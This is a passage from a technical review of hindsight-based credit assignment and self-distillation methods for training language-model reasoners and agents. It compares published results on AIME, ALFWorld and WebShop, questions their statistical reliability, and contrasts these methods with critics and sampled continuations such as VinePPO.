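The researchers then trained the model with five variants of the two-sided score. Three added a bounded token score to the reward-based advantage, and two combined the score with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The variants scored 24.2% to 33.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 64.2% for training on the outcome alone. Each figure comes from one training run, but a deficit of at least 30 points in all five is hard to attribute to chance.

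In the three additive variants, the token score never reverses the reward's sign, but that was not enough to protect them. The score could still greatly change the size of the credit. The baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the others in its group, so a failure in a group of eight with two successes has an advantage of −2/7 ≈ −0.29. The token score can add or subtract up to 0.5, so a token's credit can range from 0 to −0.79, a far larger change than the 10% in either direction that RLSD allows.

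The models trained on token scores finished 96% to 100% of their answers, compared with 77% for the outcome-only model, so unfinished answers do not explain why these models were less accurate. Their higher completion rate could mean that they had learned to stop reasoning too early.

The least certain tenth of tokens held 57% to 71% of the credit in one of the study's runs. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) found a similar concentration in another model, where 3.08% of tokens accounted for 51.78% of the total absolute likelihood gap. This concentration is reasonable in itself, because when the student is nearly certain of the next token, there is little choice to assign credit for, and even an exact score is usually close to zero. But if the score is uninformative, it has its largest effect where the solution could most easily take a different course.

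### A biology test with better results

The same check gave a very different result on biology questions from SciKnowEval, a test of scientific knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO and gave the self-teacher the correct answer. The AUC was 0.924 with the model's thinking mode off and 0.813 with it on. Accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3% with thinking off and from 26.3% to 54.3% with it on.

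They propose the AUC as a practical check before training. It matched the training results in these two systems, but the systems also differ in model, subject, hidden information and training method. The biology result is an improvement over the untrained model, with no comparison to GRPO.

### Must a good score separate successes from failures?

The Salesforce researchers go further and argue that token scores cannot rank actions correctly unless the average score separates correct attempts from incorrect ones. Whether this is true depends on the kind of score.

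If the log-odds scores for a single response are exact, their average is positive when the response succeeds and negative when it fails. Each token's score is the change it makes to the log-odds of success, so the scores add up to the final log-odds minus the initial log-odds. The outcome is certain once the response is complete, so this total is plus infinity for a success and minus infinity for a failure. Dividing it by the number of tokens to get the average does not change its sign.

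A score that only ranks the alternatives correctly in each state need not track an action's real contribution to success. Under the paper's theorem, a score gives training the same relative preferences as Q if it equals Q times a positive number plus an offset, even if both numbers vary from state to state.

For example, suppose a response contains two decisions. The first is good or poor with equal probability, and the chance of success is then 75% or 25%. The second settles the outcome. Start with the true advantages, then subtract 2 from both options at the second decision if the first was good, and add 2 to both if it was poor:

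| First decision | Second decision | Share of attempts | Total true advantage | Total after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Right | 37.5% | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Good | Wrong | 12.5% | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Poor | Right | 12.5% | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Poor | Wrong | 37.5% | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The shifted scores still rank both options correctly at every decision. They also produce the same average update, because adding a constant to the scores of all options in a state doesn't change that average. But their AUC is only 0.44, compared with 1 for the true advantages.

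This counterexample is only a partial defence of the AIME score, because the researchers centred the score by subtracting its average over the student's possible tokens in each state, which removes such offsets. If a centred score ranks the options correctly, the higher-scoring options at each decision lead to success more often, so successful attempts at a problem have a higher total on average than failed ones. The AUC does not directly compare these averages, and the researchers limited the size of the token scores, divided the totals by length and pooled different problems. The chance-level AUC is therefore strong evidence against the AIME score, but not proof.

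For agents, the check is even weaker because luck in the environment also affects the outcome. In the earlier example with success rates of 60% and 20%, exact scores have an AUC of only 0.71 because some attempts succeed after the worse action and others fail after the better one. With success rates of 52% and 48%, exact scores have an AUC of 0.52.

A high AUC also doesn't show that the intermediate steps received the right credit. A self-teacher given the answer could separate successes from failures just by raising the probability of a correct final answer and lowering that of a wrong one. This may explain part of the biology result.

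### Solutions to the wrong problem

If hindsight training works by identifying which steps lead to the right answer, the self-teacher should need information about the problem at hand. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested this by giving OPSD's self-teacher a solution to a different problem. The prompt stated that it was neither a solution nor a hint for the current one. These are the results for Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off, averaged over 48 answers per problem:

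| What the self-teacher sees | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| Solution to the same problem | 30.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% | 30.6% | 16.1% |
| One algebra solution throughout training | 35.8% | 31.9% | 17.7% |
| The same algebra solution with an error added | 36.0% | 34.9% | 18.0% |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
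| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| No solution | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, solutions to other problems beat the matching solution by 9 to 11 points on each benchmark. The extra text matters, since the physics solutions and the trivial sum hurt performance. But most of the gain did not require the right answer or even a correct derivation.

Each row is a single training run, and all the models are from the Qwen3 family. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) note that even random training signals can raise Qwen's scores, though other researchers did not find this effect in two other model families, and that changing the random seed can move an AIME score by up to 15 points. Using many samples per problem helps with the seed concern but does not capture variation between training runs. The ranking of the better rows is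 therefore uncertain, but the failures at the bottom are too large to dismiss.

The experiment shows that this kind of gain does not require a matching solution, but it leaves open whether such a solution can add to the gain. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* Their self-teacher used thinking mode to score short answers that Qwen3-1.7B had written without it. After 100 steps, accuracy had risen by 1.8 points when the self-teacher was given no solution, 1.7 when it was given another problem's answer and 3.1 when it was given a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point benefit over no solution was not statistically significant after a correction for testing six kinds of text.

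Whether the scores favoured correct solutions also depended on how the student had responded. When the self-teacher read a full reasoning trace, correct answers scored higher than incorrect ones if the student had answered directly, but lower if the student had reasoned at length. Training on the long responses also turned the gains into losses, even though the problems and hidden information were the same.

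A financial-reasoning experiment suggests that where in a solution a model is trained can matter more than the content of a hint. In *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, Yu and Gorlla (2026) had gpt-oss-20b find the first mistake in its own failed solution, with the correct answer in its prompt. Training then covered only 100 newly written tokens from that point. A specific critique raised accuracy on 238 hard problems by 3.03 points over the base model, and generic feedback such as "Your mistake is conceptual" raised it by 3.36. Both versions still relied on hindsight, because the model used the correct answer to locate the mistake, so the comparison does not show how much that location helped.

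The Salesforce paper also describes a study by Harne and colleagues, who found that the training signal from self-teachers tracked the reference solution more closely than correctness. Much of the signal fell on common words and punctuation, and the average loss per token was indistinguishable between correct and incorrect attempts. This fits the results with unrelated solutions, since a self-teacher can favor a certain way of writing without seeing the right answer.

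### Discouraging the word "wait"

Models that reason at length often recover from mistakes by stopping to reconsider. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) found that self-teachers with a worked solution discourage this. In one attempt that reached the correct answer, the word "but" had a likelihood gap of −12.70, meaning the teacher gave it about 1/330,000 of the probability the student did. In another attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the teacher disfavoured "But wait" and favoured the words that dismissed the doubt.

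Researchers trained five thinking models with full solutions in the self-teacher's prompt, and each model's average accuracy on three competitions fell, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. Several controls suggest that the teacher's access to the solution caused the drop. A 1.7-billion-parameter student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from a larger teacher without the solution, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher could see it. Showing a self-teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution. The harm appeared mainly when the models could write 32,000 tokens or more. At limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better.

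After training, words associated with checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, and words associated with backtracking and hedging also became slightly rarer. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that this caused the loss of accuracy. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found the same negative scores on correction words in the setting where training helped and in the one where it hurt, which is a reason to doubt a causal link. Reducing the training pressure on those words also barely changed how often the student used them.

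In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted the self-teacher's internal activations to encourage reconsideration and discourage references to the hidden solution. Accuracy on AIME and HMMT improved over ordinary OPSD, and both behaviours returned to the base model's rates. This supports the idea that suppressed reconsideration contributes to ordinary OPSD's lower accuracy. But steering changes the self-teacher's predictions for many tokens at once, so the correction words themselves may be more a symptom than the cause.

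### A switch for longer reasoning

He, Li and colleagues proposed in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (November 2026) that self-teachers mainly control how long a student reasons. In their account, moving the student towards a self-teacher that has a solution shortens the reasoning, and moving the student away lengthens it.

OPSD often improves accuracy even though it is meant to move the student towards the self-teacher. He et al. show that its loss can instead move the student away, because it caps how much each possible token can contribute to the forward KL it minimises. Tokens at the cap, which are the ones the self-teacher favours, no longer affect the gradient.

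The size choice in the sneaker errand shows the effect. The student gives size 9 a probability of 0.625, and an exact self-teacher gives it 0.9375. Size 9 therefore contributes 0.9375 × ln(0.9375 / 0.625) = 0.38 to the loss, far above the cap of 10⁻⁷ that He and colleagues use, so only size 8 affects the update. Reducing size 8's contribution means making it more likely. Their formula gives the student a target of 0.586 for size 9, so training lowers the probability of the better choice even though the self-teacher is exactly right. Zhang, Chow and colleagues used a cap of 0.05, which would have the same effect here but would not apply to smaller disagreements.

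Training with the uncapped loss brought the student closer to the self-teacher, shortened its answers and lowered its accuracy. With the cap, the student moved away from the self-teacher, the 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, and its answers grew from about 5,800 to 13,200 tokens.

He and colleagues then moved the student away deliberately, with a method called Teacher Reversal Alignment (TRA). If p is the student's probability for a token and q the self-teacher's, TRA trains towards probabilities proportional to p × (p / q)ⁿ, where n sets the strength. Thinking mode stayed off throughout. The last column shows the scores that Kaur and colleagues measured for the same untrained models with thinking mode on:

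| Model | Before training | After TRA | Untrained, thinking mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4% | 41.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 67.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.1% | 73.8% | 75.8% |

The two studies used different token limits, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, TRA seems largely to have restored an ability the models already had. Unrelated solutions worked nearly as well, with peaks of 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5%. When both kinds of solution noticeably changed a token's probability, they changed it in the same direction more than 91% of the time.

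Longer reasoning is only part of the explanation. When the self-teacher saw only an answer that matched the student's own, TRA made the smallest model's responses about eight times longer but raised its accuracy by only two points. At full strength, TRA made all three models write until they hit the 32,000-token limit, and their accuracy fell to zero. The title's "never" is also too strong, because these experiments used mathematics problems that the models could often solve by reasoning for longer, whereas an agent may need to learn something specific, like which tool to use.

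### What changes when an agent sees a skill

*PR-OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that hindsight changed the probabilities of fewer than a quarter of an agent's tokens in ALFWorld, and of almost none of the tokens in its commands. After each attempt, the model wrote a short skill describing what had worked or gone wrong, then calculated the probability of each token in its own messages with and without that skill in the prompt. The model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it calculates probabilities, changed for more than 80% of tokens. The paper's text does not state how large a difference counted as a change.

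The lack of change in the commands is not necessarily a failure, because an agent often names its next command in the preceding reasoning. Once the agent has written "I should take the mug", the command to take the mug is nearly certain with or without hindsight, so any credit belongs to the earlier reasoning.

A second test is more worrying for token scores. Li, Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell whether the skill in the prompt came from the attempt being scored or from another attempt. Classifiers using token probabilities were right 50% to 52% of the time, about chance, while those using hidden states from a middle layer reached 65% on one model and 79% on another. The probability changes therefore carried little information about which attempt the skill came from. This resembles the result in mathematics, where related and unrelated solutions had similar effects. More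 complex classifiers might find information that these missed, and recognising the right skill differs from judging an action's value.

The difference also appeared in training. The same partly trained 3-billion-parameter agent reached 57.8% success on ALFWorld when trained to match the self-teacher's token probabilities, 66.4% when trained with GRPO, and 72.7% when trained to match the self-teacher's hidden states. With a 1.7-billion-parameter agent, matching hidden states directly did worse than GRPO, and the method worked only with a small additional network. Each result comes from one training run and 128 test episodes, so the 8.6-point gap between GRPO and matching token probabilities is a difference of 11 episodes.

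### When an imperfect score can still help

Some hindsight scores may still be useful. Random errors average out over training, and a small weight limits the noise they add, but a consistent bias, such as one against "wait", does not average out. The Salesforce researchers make the same distinction, and their failed runs show that training can fail even with the reward in the formula if the token score is large.

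Some scores contain useful information about where credit belongs. In Zhai and colleagues' database experiment, shuffling the weights among tokens removed the gain. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares 16 kinds of hidden information on three agent benchmarks. Random selection did worse than choosing, for each task, the information that most strongly targeted the self-teacher's disagreement with the student at mistaken steps. Choosing by reverse KL, which measures overall disagreement, could favour misleading information.

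A control with an unrelated context could also help isolate the useful part of a score. Ichihara and colleagues describe Purified OPSD, which suppresses preferences that come from the reference solution itself by using an additional teacher that sees only that solution, without the question.

### Comparing scores with real continuations

The most direct test would measure Q and compare it with the score:

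1. Choose decisions from many attempts, including some where the hindsight score is small.
2. At each one, select several possible actions, including some that the agent did not take.
3. Return to the same state, force each action in turn, and let the student continue many times without hindsight. Its success rate estimates Q.
4. Compare these estimates with the hindsight scores for the same actions, then repeat the scoring with an unrelated context as a control.

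Whole messages would be easier to test than tokens, because a single token often has a tiny effect. If two actions have success rates of 60% and 20%, 20 continuations of each would usually reveal the difference. If the rates are 52% and 48%, it would take about 1,250 of each to make the expected difference twice its standard error. The environment must also be able to return to the same state. Yeo and colleagues similarly replayed old attempts up to a chosen turn, but to test written corrections.

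*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) partly addresses this question by measuring the self-teacher's signal on passages with known reasoning errors. This is more specific than comparing whole attempts, but knowing where an error occurs doesn't show how much it reduces the chance of success. An arithmetic slip may matter little if the model usually rechecks its work, while an error-free but unhelpful approach can use up all the remaining tokens.

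## Do agents trained this way succeed more often?

On ALFWorld and WebShop, agents trained with hindsight credit usually succeed more often than those trained with plain GRPO. The table shows the main results for Qwen2.5 models. In each pair, the first figure is the GRPO score the paper used for comparison.

| Method | Model | Training steps | Runs | Test tasks | Source of GRPO score | ALFWorld | WebShop |
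|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 7B | 150 | 3 | Not stated | Earlier paper | 77.6% → 91.4% | 66.1% → 73.8% |
| HCAPO with smoothing | 7B | 150 | 3 | Not stated | Earlier paper | 77.6% → 96.9% | Not reported |
| RELACE | 1.5B | At least 200 | Not stated | 128 | Earlier paper | 77.86% → 96.35% | 71.35% → 79.43% |
| GraphHCA | 7B | 150 | 3 | Not stated | Not stated | 73.4% → 96.9% | 75.4% → 82.4% |
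| RLSD | 7B | 200 | 3 | 128 | Same study | 70.57% → 73.96% | 66.15% → 69.01% |
| SHARPO | 7B | 200 | 3 | 128 | Same study | 70.57% → 84.90% | 66.15% → 75.26% |

The HCAPO scores come from Tan and colleagues, the RELACE scores from Chakrabarti and Indurthi, and the GraphHCA scores from Zhu, Ren and colleagues. Du and colleagues ran both RLSD and their own method, SHARPO. They tested SHARPO at two strengths, and the table shows the better result on each benchmark.

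Not every hindsight method beats GRPO. HP-RLVR, which makes one attempt per task instead of eight, scored lower than GRPO on ALFWorld at all three model sizes.

### Why the rows are not a ranking

GRPO's ALFWorld score with the 7-billion-parameter model ranges from 70.6% in SHARPO's paper to 83.3% in RELACE's. Its WebShop score ranges from 66.1% to 75.4%. These differences are as large as many of the improvements in the table.

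Whether HCAPO beats a baseline can depend on which paper's baseline score is used. HCAPO's 73.8% on WebShop is 7.7 points above the GRPO score in its own paper, but 1.2 points below the GRPO score of 75.0% in RELACE's table. HCAPO's ranking against GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state without hindsight scoring, also changes between papers. In HCAPO's paper, HCAPO leads GiGPO by 0.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.0 on WebShop. Zhu, Ren and colleagues list much higher GiGPO scores, which put GiGPO ahead of HCAPO by 2.4 points on ALFWorld and 8.2 on WebShop.

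Differences in training and testing probably explain much of this. Du and colleagues used half the learning rate that Tan and colleagues did. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates published results by software version and by whether WebShop allowed 15 or 30 steps. The "±" figures can also measure different things. Those in that paper for ALFWorld come from testing one selected model three times, so they leave out variation between training runs.

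Small test sets add more uncertainty. With 128 tasks, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points at a success rate of 90% and 3.8 points at 75%. Averaging three training runs doesn't remove this error if all three are tested on the same tasks. RELACE's 79.43% on WebShop matches 305 successes in 384 attempts, which suggests three tests of 128 tasks. The next-best method in its table, GraphGPO, scored 78.65%, which would be 302 successes in 384 attempts.

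Larger tests are practical. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses 420 ALFWorld tasks in rooms seen during training, 420 in unseen rooms and 500 WebShop tasks. This reduces the standard errors to about 1.5 points at a 90% success rate on each ALFWorld set and 1.9 points at a 75% success rate on WebShop. It also trains its main ALFWorld methods on the same three sequences of games, so no method gets an easier sequence.

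Zhang declines to rank methods by results from different papers. Likewise, AgentOPSD's 89.1% on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model does not show that it is better than SHARPO or worse than HCAPO with smoothing.

### Comparisons within one study

SHARPO has some of the cleanest evidence of an improvement over GRPO, because Du and colleagues trained every method with the same model, prompts, reward and number of steps. These are their results, with the standard deviation between runs:

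| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.57 ± 7.83% | 66.15 ± 1.19% |
| SDAR | 67.19 ± 9.50% | 61.72 ± 6.10% |
| RLSD | 73.96 ± 5.76% | 69.01 ± 6.31% |
| GRPO with OPSD | 72.92 ± 4.51% | 69.01 ± 3.16% |
| StepOPSD, better setting | 78.12 ± 3.41% | 69.27 ± 1.63% |
| SHARPO, better setting | 84.90 ± 1.19% | 75.26 ± 1.19% |

SHARPO's lead over GRPO is about three times its standard error on ALFWorld and nine times on WebShop, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. RLSD's leads of 3.4 and 2.9 points are smaller than their standard errors. SDAR, which adds a selective self-distillation loss to GRPO, did worse than GRPO on both benchmarks.

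It is less clear that hindsight produced this improvement, since SHARPO also adjusts credit for segment length. At the weaker setting (λ = 0.05), the hindsight score can change a token's credit by at most 4% of its GRPO value. Yet this setting scored 84.9% on ALFWorld, slightly more than the 84.4% at four times the strength. The two settings also differed by 16 points on tasks that involve heating an object, so results for individual task types are unreliable.

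A more direct test of hindsight comes from TRIAL, the method in *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. TRIAL keeps GRPO's update and adds self-distillation, in which the self-teacher reads the environment's response to each turn. It works as follows:

1. For every token, calculate the likelihood gap and limit it to between −2 and 2. The gap's sign sets the direction of the extra update.
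2. Average the absolute gaps within each turn.
3. Divide each turn's average by the average over the whole attempt to get the turn's weight. Three equally long turns with average gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.
4. Multiply the gaps by these weights, and add the resulting loss to GRPO's with a small coefficient from step 25 onwards.

To check whether the weights matter, the researchers trained one version with every weight set to 1 and another with the weights shuffled among the turns of each attempt. The results are for Qwen3-1.7B:

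| Method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.9% | 58.2% | 56.4% |
| Equal weights | 60.0% | 57.5% | 62.8% |
| Shuffled weights | 66.4% | 64.2% | 56.8% |
| TRIAL | 68.6% | 68.7% | 75.2% |

On WebShop, TRIAL succeeded on 92 more of 500 tasks than a version with its weights shuffled across turns, a gain of 18.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the hindsight gaps contained useful information about which turns to emphasise, even though the environment's response can reveal the action. On ALFWorld, TRIAL won only three more games than the shuffled version out of 140 in seen rooms, and six more out of 134 in unseen rooms. Each result comes from one training run, so even the WebShop result needs repeating.

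RELACE may also speed up learning. After 50 training steps on WebShop, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 39.1% of tasks when trained with RELACE and 23.7% when trained with GiGPO. By step 100, the figures were 60.9% and 48.2%. The two methods use different discounts, though, which could account for some of the faster progress.

### Have other groups repeated the results?

The GraphHCA and RELACE tables include HCAPO but repeat the scores that Tan and colleagues reported, so they add no evidence about how well HCAPO works.

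RLSD has a better record, because two groups other than its inventors trained agents with it:

| Study | Model | Benchmark | GRPO | RLSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPO | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| SHARPO | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| TRIAL | Qwen2.5-3B | ALFWorld, seen rooms | 58.6% | 76.4% |
| TRIAL | Qwen2.5-3B | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | 50.7% | 70.9% |
| TRIAL | Qwen2.5-3B | WebShop | 66.2% | 68.8% |
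| TRIAL | Qwen3-1.7B | ALFWorld, seen rooms | 62.9% | 60.7% |
| TRIAL | Qwen3-1.7B | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | 58.2% | 56.7% |
| TRIAL | Qwen3-1.7B | WebShop | 56.4% | 68.4% |

RLSD beat GRPO in six of the eight comparisons, including all three on WebShop. It did better here than in text-only reasoning, where three groups found it slightly worse than GRPO. But the two largest gains, 17.8 and 20.2 points, come from the same pair of training runs. GRPO's ALFWorld score varied widely between runs in SHARPO's study, so an unlucky GRPO run could explain part of the gap. Both groups were also proposing their own methods, so they had little reason to tune RLSD well.

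### A small trained model against GPT-5.6 Sol

Chakrabarti and Indurthi also list general-purpose models that received instructions but no training on the tasks:

| Model | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | WebShop average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.0% | 23.7% | 31.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 35.9% | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 80.8% | 22.3% | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 86.0% | 25.3% | 28.0 |
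| RELACE, 1.5B | 96.35% | 79.43% | 90.90 |

A trained model with 1.5 billion parameters beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 10 points on ALFWorld and 54 on WebShop. This doesn't mean it is a better agent in general, because it was trained through thousands of attempts in the same environment it is tested in, while GPT-5.6 Sol was only prompted.

The two benchmarks also respond differently to general ability. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, success rose by 38 points on ALFWorld but by less than two on WebShop. The WebShop scores may explain why. If 25.3% of attempts earn the full 100 points, they contribute 25.3 points to the average score of 28.0, so the failed attempts average only 3.6 points each. Buying the right sneakers in the wrong size would earn 75, so few of the failures can be near misses of that kind.

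Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts must have scored close to zero, the score for ending without a purchase. The model may have run out of steps, repeated itself or written commands in the wrong format. Choosing a product of the wrong type could also give a very low score. RELACE's failed attempts average about 56 points, so even when that agent fails, it usually buys something that meets part of the request.

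Chakrabarti and Indurthi do not explain how they ran the general-purpose models, so the cause is hard to determine. The setup may put these models at a disadvantage. In the HCAPO and GraphHCA experiments, for example, the agent sees only its two most recent steps, and a model trained under this restriction can learn to work around it.

WebShop success therefore partly measures familiarity with one simulated shop and its rules. It can still show whether one training method teaches those rules better than another, but a 10-point gain doesn't imply a similar gain on real shopping sites. On ALFWorld, the best methods leave little room for improvement, since an agent with a 96.9% success rate fails only four of 128 tasks.

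### Harder tasks

Tan and colleagues also tested HCAPO on questions that require a search engine, with at most four turns per question. They trained on two sets of questions and tested on seven. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they report an average of 48.3% for HCAPO and 47.2% for GiGPO. But HCAPO's seven scores average 47.3%, which reduces its lead from 1.1 points to 0.1. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the same correction lowers HCAPO's average from 44.3% to 43.5%, which is still 1.4 points above GiGPO's. The comparison has no plain GRPO baseline.

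Gains in customer service and tool use vary in size. HINT beat GRPO by only 1.7 points on τ-bench retail, while HINT-SD led by about 10 points on function calling. Both methods add written feedback, so their results are weaker evidence about methods that only rescore existing text.

Software engineering would be a harder test, because attempts in the setup Zhang describes are about ten times as long as HCAPO's on WebShop. Credit assignment should matter more in such long attempts, but the self-teacher would also have to judge early actions whose effects appear dozens of turns later. The ALFWorld and WebShop results for HCAPO, RELACE and SHARPO do not show how well it would do this.

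### Better decisions or better recovery?

An agent can succeed more often without making better decisions at each step, because it may make just as many mistakes but get better at fixing them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), using Qwen3 models trained mainly with GRPO.

They first varied the number of turns the agent could use. FrozenLake asks it to cross a grid, DeepCoder-MT to write a program and revise it after seeing test results, BFCL to call functions, and InterCode-SQL to query a database. The figures show how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded with the 4-billion-parameter model:

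| Task | Untrained, quarter of the turns | GRPO, quarter of the turns | Untrained, all turns | GRPO, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

Training helped on every task when the agent had all its turns, but not when it had only a quarter of them. Some tasks are impossible in so few turns. But a DeepCoder-MT program can in principle be right on the first try, and the trained model still did worse there.

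The researchers put both models in the same situations and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT situations. But after the researchers deliberately inserted a mistake, its actions were better in 65.7% of situations on FrozenLake and 67.3% on DeepCoder-MT. When both models continued from such mistakes, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time on FrozenLake, compared with 38.6% for the other model, and 38.5% of the time on DeepCoder-MT, compared with 22.9%.

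GRPO's gains on these tasks therefore seem to come largely from recovery. The claim that individual decisions did not improve depends partly on how the study measured them. For FrozenLake, it scored each move by how well the agent could do if it played perfectly afterward, whereas training rewards moves that work out when the agent continues with its own imperfect policy. An agent that makes mistakes may do better on a longer route that leaves room for error, but that route would score lower on this measure. The DeepCoder-MT measure counts how many tests a program passes immediately, so it gives no credit for a draft that helps the agent find a bug.

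More precise credit can improve individual decisions. On FrozenLake, where the agent often returns to the same square, GiGPO can compare different moves from the same position. The model trained with GiGPO made better moves than the untrained model, both in ordinary situations and after mistakes. On DeepCoder-MT, where situations rarely repeat, GiGPO did not consistently improve individual decisions.

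Turn limits, like credit assignment, can encourage better early decisions, because a tight limit leaves the agent less time to fix early mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues also trained agents with a different turn limit for each task, leaving GRPO's credit rule unchanged. On DeepCoder-MT, this raised success from 29.2% to 38.1% when agents had a quarter of the turns, and from 59.0% to 61.2% when they had all of them.

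The study did not include hindsight methods. Testing HCAPO and SHARPO with fewer turns would help show whether their gains come from better decisions or better recovery. DeepCoder-MT would be a particularly useful test because HCAPO and SHARPO, unlike GiGPO, can score an action without finding another attempt that reached the same state.

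## How does hindsight scoring compare with learned value functions and extra sampling?

Hindsight methods infer an action's credit from a change in its probability. A more direct approach estimates the chance of success before and after the action and takes the difference. The estimates can come from a critic, from extra attempts that continue from the same point, or from attempts that happened to pass through the same state.

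### Credit from a critic

A critic predicts V at every token or turn, and the one-step formula turns its predictions into credit:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The immediate reward rₜ is 0 until the attempt ends, and V is 0 after that. In the failed sneaker purchase, the exact values before the four actions are 0.25, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.10. With γ = 1, the formula gives credits of +0.25, +0.10, −0.50 and −0.10, which are the true advantages. If the critic doesn't account for the wrong size and predicts 0.45 after the agent selects it, selecting size 8 gets −0.15 and clicking "Buy" gets −0.45. Most of the blame then goes to the click instead of the size selection.

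Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the policy, usually adds later differences to the first one. This is called generalized advantage estimation:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step formula. If λ and γ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each credit is the final reward minus V(sₜ). Even with a perfect critic, the steps in the failed purchase then get credits of −0.25, −0.50, −0.60 and −0.10. These credits are right on average over many attempts, but they penalize the good search in this one. Raising λ makes training less sensitive to the critic's errors but more sensitive to luck in each outcome.

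*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate critics are in mathematics by letting the model continue from each step 256 times to estimate the real chance of success. For most of training, the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, even though critics in these experiments explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes. A critic can explain much of that variance just by separating easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare two steps in the same solution. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of solutions, where the text was less similar to its training data. The critic and its optimiser needed 112 GB of memory.

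An older way to handle delayed rewards is to redistribute them. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a recurrent network to read an episode step by step and predict the total reward. It then splits the predicted total into contributions from each state and action, as described in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023). One way to do this is to reward the agent at each step with the change in the prediction, so an accurate predictor would give +0.25 as soon as the agent typed the good search. The agent no longer has to wait for its reward, but the predictor must learn from the same sparse outcomes as a critic.

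### Sampling continuations

VinePPO replaces the critic with extra sampling. At each step boundary in a solution, the model samples K continuations (nine by default), and their average reward is the estimate of V. The difference between successive estimates is the credit for every token in the step between them. The method does not train on the continuations.

The estimate is unbiased for any K, but it is noisy. Its standard error is

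√( V(1 − V) / K )

With nine continuations, the standard error of an estimate of V is 0.16 when V is 0.60. A credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its error is larger. Opening the right product raises V from 0.50 to 0.60, but the standard error of this +0.10 credit would be 0.23, so the estimate would often have the wrong sign. Selecting size 8 has a credit of −0.50 with a standard error of 0.19, so nine continuations would usually be enough to detect it.

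Kazemnejad and colleagues report that 70% to 90% of VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the value estimated from 256 samples, compared with at most 65% of the critic's estimates. Most of VinePPO's accurate estimates probably came from states where success or failure was nearly certain. If the true value is 0.5, the average of nine continuations cannot fall within 0.05 of it, because the closest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9.

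In these experiments, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in less time despite the extra sampling. Each training step took up to five times as long as PPO's with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and twice as long with the 7-billion-parameter one, but VinePPO needed about a third of the total time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger.

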